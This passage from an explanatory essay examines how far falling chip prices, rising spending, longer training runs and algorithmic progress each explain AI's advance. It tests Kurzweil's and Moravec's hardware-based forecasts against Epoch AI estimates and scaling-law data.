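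This result depends on who counts the milestones. Modis does not discuss deep learning, which many people would now count as one. He also admits that the original data were poor. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online, another was Modis's own guesses, and recent events may seem more important because people remember them better. Nordmann relied on similar judgments when he argued that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw more important inventions than he did. Readers replied with long lists of inventions from Nordmann's lifetime, but neither side's list is good evidence about hardware.

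### Do better computers speed up their own improvement?

In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil predicted that the feedback from better computers to better designs would continue when technology "takes full control of its own progression". Chip designers depend on computers, but growth can accelerate only if better tools more than offset the increasing difficulty of the work.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured that difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the total research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have employed. Between 1971 and 2014 that number grew 18-fold, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell to an eighteenth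 of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years.

The doubling time did not shorten at all, although by Kurzweil's equation, 18 times as much research should have cut it from two years to about six weeks.

Bloom and colleagues' figure may overstate the decline, because chip researchers also worked on goals that transistor counts don't measure, such as saving power. The figure also doesn't rule out the feedback. Without better design software, the industry might have needed 100 times as many researchers, or progress might have stopped. But in that case, the feedback would have helped keep growth exponential rather than make it accelerate.

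Part of the steady pace has a simpler explanation. Mollick points out that forecasts based on Moore's law became production goals, which then seemed to confirm the law. If companies decide in advance how fast to improve and hire as many researchers as they need, a smooth curve reflects their planning as well as their technology. Companies have no such plan for a technology that nobody sells yet.

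AI might strengthen the feedback by doing the researchers' work itself. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a learning system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. Andrew Kahng, who once chaired the chip industry roadmap's design group, praised the result at first. He then led an attempt to reproduce it, in which older methods generally did better, and withdrew his praise in 2023. Google, which has used the method for several generations of its own AI chips, replied that Kahng's group had not trained the system properly.

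Other examples are less controversial. Nvidia has to redraw a library of several thousand small circuits for each new manufacturing process, which used to take about ten people most of a year. Bill Dally said in 2022 that an AI program could do 92 percent of the library in a few days on a couple of GPUs. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip and had found faster code that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. With the faster code, an AI system slightly shortened the training of its own successors, which is the loop Kurzweil described.

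Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to programs. Suppose that a new chip takes 24 months, half of it for design and half for manufacturing and testing. If AI makes design ten times faster, the project takes

12/10 + 12 = 13.2 months,

so chips arrive about 1.8 times as often. Even instant design could only double the pace. And new designs can't supply better transistors, which depend on factories that take years to build. AI would have to speed up that physical work too before price-performance could accelerate for long.

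Today's AI systems are much more capable than the ones in these examples, so their contribution may grow quickly. But by 2025 price-performance was still growing no faster than its average for 1940 to 2002, when people did nearly all the research.

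## How far forecasts of machine intelligence depended on cheaper computing

AI has improved much faster than computing has become cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. Companies made up the difference by spending more and training longer, and researchers got better models from the same amount of computing. Cheaper chips explain about a quarter of the growth in training compute and, by a rough calculation, about an eighth of the growth in what the models can do.

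### Cheaper chips, more chips and longer training

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. For one training run,

training compute = (operations per second per dollar) × (dollars' worth of chips) × (seconds of training).

The yearly growth rates of the three factors multiply in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. For training compute to rise fivefold, the value of the chips in use must therefore have grown each year by a factor of

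5 ÷ (1.49 × 1.4) ≈ 2.4.

| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49 times | 0.58 | 25% |
| Value of the chips | 2.4 times | 1.26 | 54% |
| Length of training | 1.4 times | 0.49 | 21% |
| Training compute | 5 times | 2.32 | 100% |

Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which supports this breakdown because the table implies 2.4 × 1.4 ≈ 3.4. If training compute grew only fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's earlier range, price-performance would explain 29 percent of the growth. But the 49 percent rate for price-performance comes from chips bought between 2023 and 2025. At the 35 percent a year that Epoch AI uses as a longer-run average, price-performance would explain 19 percent of a fivefold annual rise in compute.

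Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Chips that improved by 49 percent a year would have contributed about a tenfold increase over that time. Better chips alone would take 23 years to produce 10,000-fold growth at that rate, and 13 years even at Kurzweil's yearly doubling.

Epoch AI also divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. Each year, chip speed grew 1.41-fold, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold, and training time grew 1.53-fold. The number of chips contributed most, accounting for about 40 percent of the growth overall and closer to half among the five largest models of each period.

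According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, roughly tripling each year. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year over the same period. More efficient chips therefore accounted for only about a 1.3-fold increase each year, and the rest came from running more chips.

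### Limits on time and money

Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a company that starts later can use better chips and better methods. Suppose that a run must finish on a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that starts L years before the deadline, with the chips and methods of its first day, achieves a result proportional to

L × e^(−gL).

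The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of chip performance and training methods. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold, so g = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is about 8.6 months. On current trends, training runs for the leading models will reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. If methods improve sixfold a year, the best length is less than six months. Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies add chips faster.

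Spending has a more obvious limit. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. The leading laboratories can grow faster than this total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing each year while the world triples its own, a 20 percent share grows to more than 80 percent in five years. Anthropic is already growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

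After that, the laboratories' computing can grow only as fast as the world's. If chips improve by 49 percent a year, quadrupling the world's AI computing annually would require investment to grow about 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach $139 trillion in 2032, more than the world's current annual output. Moore got a similarly absurd result when he plotted his industry's revenue against the world's GDP.

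The large cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year. At that rate, $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to $14 trillion in 2032, about an eighth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this growth can't continue unless AI itself dramatically accelerates the economy.

If spending levelled off, computing would continue to grow because companies would still buy better chips each year. But improvements in price-performance, a fairly small contributor since 2020, would become the main source of that growth. Forecasts for the 2030s may therefore depend more on the hardware trend than AI's progress in the early 2020s did.

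### Getting more from the same computing

Algorithmic progress means that a model needs less computing to reach the same result. It is difficult to measure because AI models soon score close to 100 percent on any given test, and older and newer models have often taken different ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that

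score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k is the capability gained from more computing, and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation had four models that Meta built in the same way with different amounts of computing, so differences within a generation show the effect of computing alone. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

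e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations give about fivefold and fourfold, and the third gives twentyfold. The full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale.

The equation can also show how much of AI's progress came from cheaper chips. Yearly growth in capability splits into three parts:

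- cheaper chips: 0.168 × ln 1.49 ≈ 0.07
- more spending and longer training: 0.168 × ln(5/1.49) ≈ 0.20
- better methods: ≈ 0.30

These add up to 0.57, close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured for the leading models. Cheaper chips account for about an eighth of the total. That share is more stable than the estimate of algorithmic progress, because it varies only from about 8 to 14 percent across the three Llama generations.

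Still, an eighth is too low as an estimate of everything that cheap computing contributed, because researchers need computers to find better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling the computing available for experiments would then speed up progress by 2^0.45, or about 37 percent, with no extra researchers.

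Some methods also bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a change saves 10 percent on a small training run and makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. This may be one reason small experiments find slower progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public methods and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave a 44-fold gain, or only about 1.9-fold a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it left out the later stages that have produced much of the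 recent progress.

The cost of using a finished model has fallen quickly too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked at models that anyone may download and run, because competition leaves little profit in those prices, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. Better methods accounted for about a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost $67 after a year if chips improved by 49 percent and methods stayed the same, and about $22 if methods improved too.

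The cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models were larger and did more computation before answering. On the science test, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on each run.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but argues against using it alone to limit AI development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*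 (2026), Kaplan thinks that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capability, though he still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Those two opinions are compatible. The figure of 10^26 covers one training run and leaves out the experiments that taught Anthropic how to train so efficiently. Kaplan's "dominated" is stronger than the half that Ho and colleagues' figures imply, but their data end in 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from 13 models that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Chip prices showed no comparable change. The improvement in capability test scores sped up much less than the fall in loss, so the loss figures may exaggerate how much better the models became.

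### Pinker's pixie dust

In 2008, Steven Pinker compared processing power to pixie dust, objecting to the step from fast hardware to intelligence. In the same special report, *The Singularity*, John Horgan similarly wrote that intelligence requires software as much as hardware. At the time, the world's fastest computers could simulate nuclear explosions but not hold a conversation, and nobody knew how to write a program that would let them.

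Researchers got around this problem by having the computer learn most of the program from data. More processing power then did help, and quite predictably. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss falls as a power of the computing used to train it:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Ten times the computing lowers loss by about 11 percent. Within each generation of Llama models, the methods stayed the same, and the models trained with more computing were also more capable.

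One case comes from the special report itself. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description. They wrote that no machine came close to passing, and called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Large neural networks can now do this routinely. (Koch and Tononi meant it as a test for consciousness, which is a separate matter.)

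Pinker was therefore wrong if he meant that adding hardware would achieve little. But under the power law, halving the loss through hardware alone takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing. The law also describes only machines that already have a good learning method and enough text to learn from.

OpenAI's models support the other half of Pinker's point. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had a lower pretraining loss than o3, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability, and o3 scored 149. Three successive Claude models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The improvement came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success. This training also uses a lot of computing, but somebody had to work out what to do with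 that computing.

Epoch AI found that the leading models' capability grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, but chip price-performance was almost flat until the middle of that year. The dates do not have to match closely, because companies train on chips they bought months earlier, but a sudden improvement in chips clearly did not cause the acceleration.

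More computing has not yet produced AI that can reliably do a wide range of work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

### Why nobody waited for the $1,000 brain

Kurzweil and Moravec based their dates for machine intelligence on when $1,000 would buy a computer that performs as many operations per second as a brain. That comparison leaves out the computation needed for training. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In its first thirty years, a brain performs about 2 × 10^25 operations by Kurzweil's 2001 estimate, a fifth of that threshold, and about 10^23 by Moravec's, a thousandth of it. Neither man's method determines which of these amounts, if either, a machine needs to learn what a person knows.

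How much computing is affordable also depends on who pays for it. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Nobody would spend that on a personal computer, but a company can copy the trained model and spread the cost over 100 million users, at about $1.40 each.

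Moravec and Vinge had expected sufficient hardware to arrive before the software. For personal computers the order was reversed, because useful methods appeared while the hardware was still too expensive for individuals. Companies bought the hardware in bulk and sold access to the results. AI could therefore advance this far even though $1,000 still buys only about a twentieth of the computing Kurzweil forecast for 2023.

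### What the forecasters can claim

In hindsight, the clock-speed stall of 2004–2005 was weak evidence against the forecasts of machine intelligence, because neural networks run well on thousands of slow processors. AI made its greatest advances over the next two decades, while clock speeds hardly rose.

Chip price-performance, the quantity that the hardware law describes, has fallen well short of Kurzweil's curve. Most of the growth in training compute since 2020 has come from larger budgets and longer runs, so it does not show that the law was right. A government could have built a bigger computer in 1990 by spending more, but that would not have been evidence of accelerating returns.

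However, yearly growth rates since 2020 don't show how much the laboratories owed to earlier progress. The gaming cards of 2023 delivered about 210 times as much computing per dollar as those of 2006. If AI chips had improved only that much, the $140 million training run would have cost about $30 billion in 2006. By Kurzweil's own figure, an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, it would have cost $1.6 trillion. No company would have paid either sum to find out whether a method worked. Decades of exponential growth in price-performance made the experiment affordable, though that growth did not have to accelerate to do so.

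Kurzweil forecast when $1,000 would buy a given amount of computing, such as a brain's worth, so a company spending $10 billion in three months does not fulfil his forecast. He might reply that his model always included growing expenditure, and that spending on AI has grown enormously. But in his equations the extra money pays for research that makes each dollar of computing go further, and the laboratories mostly spent theirs on more chips.
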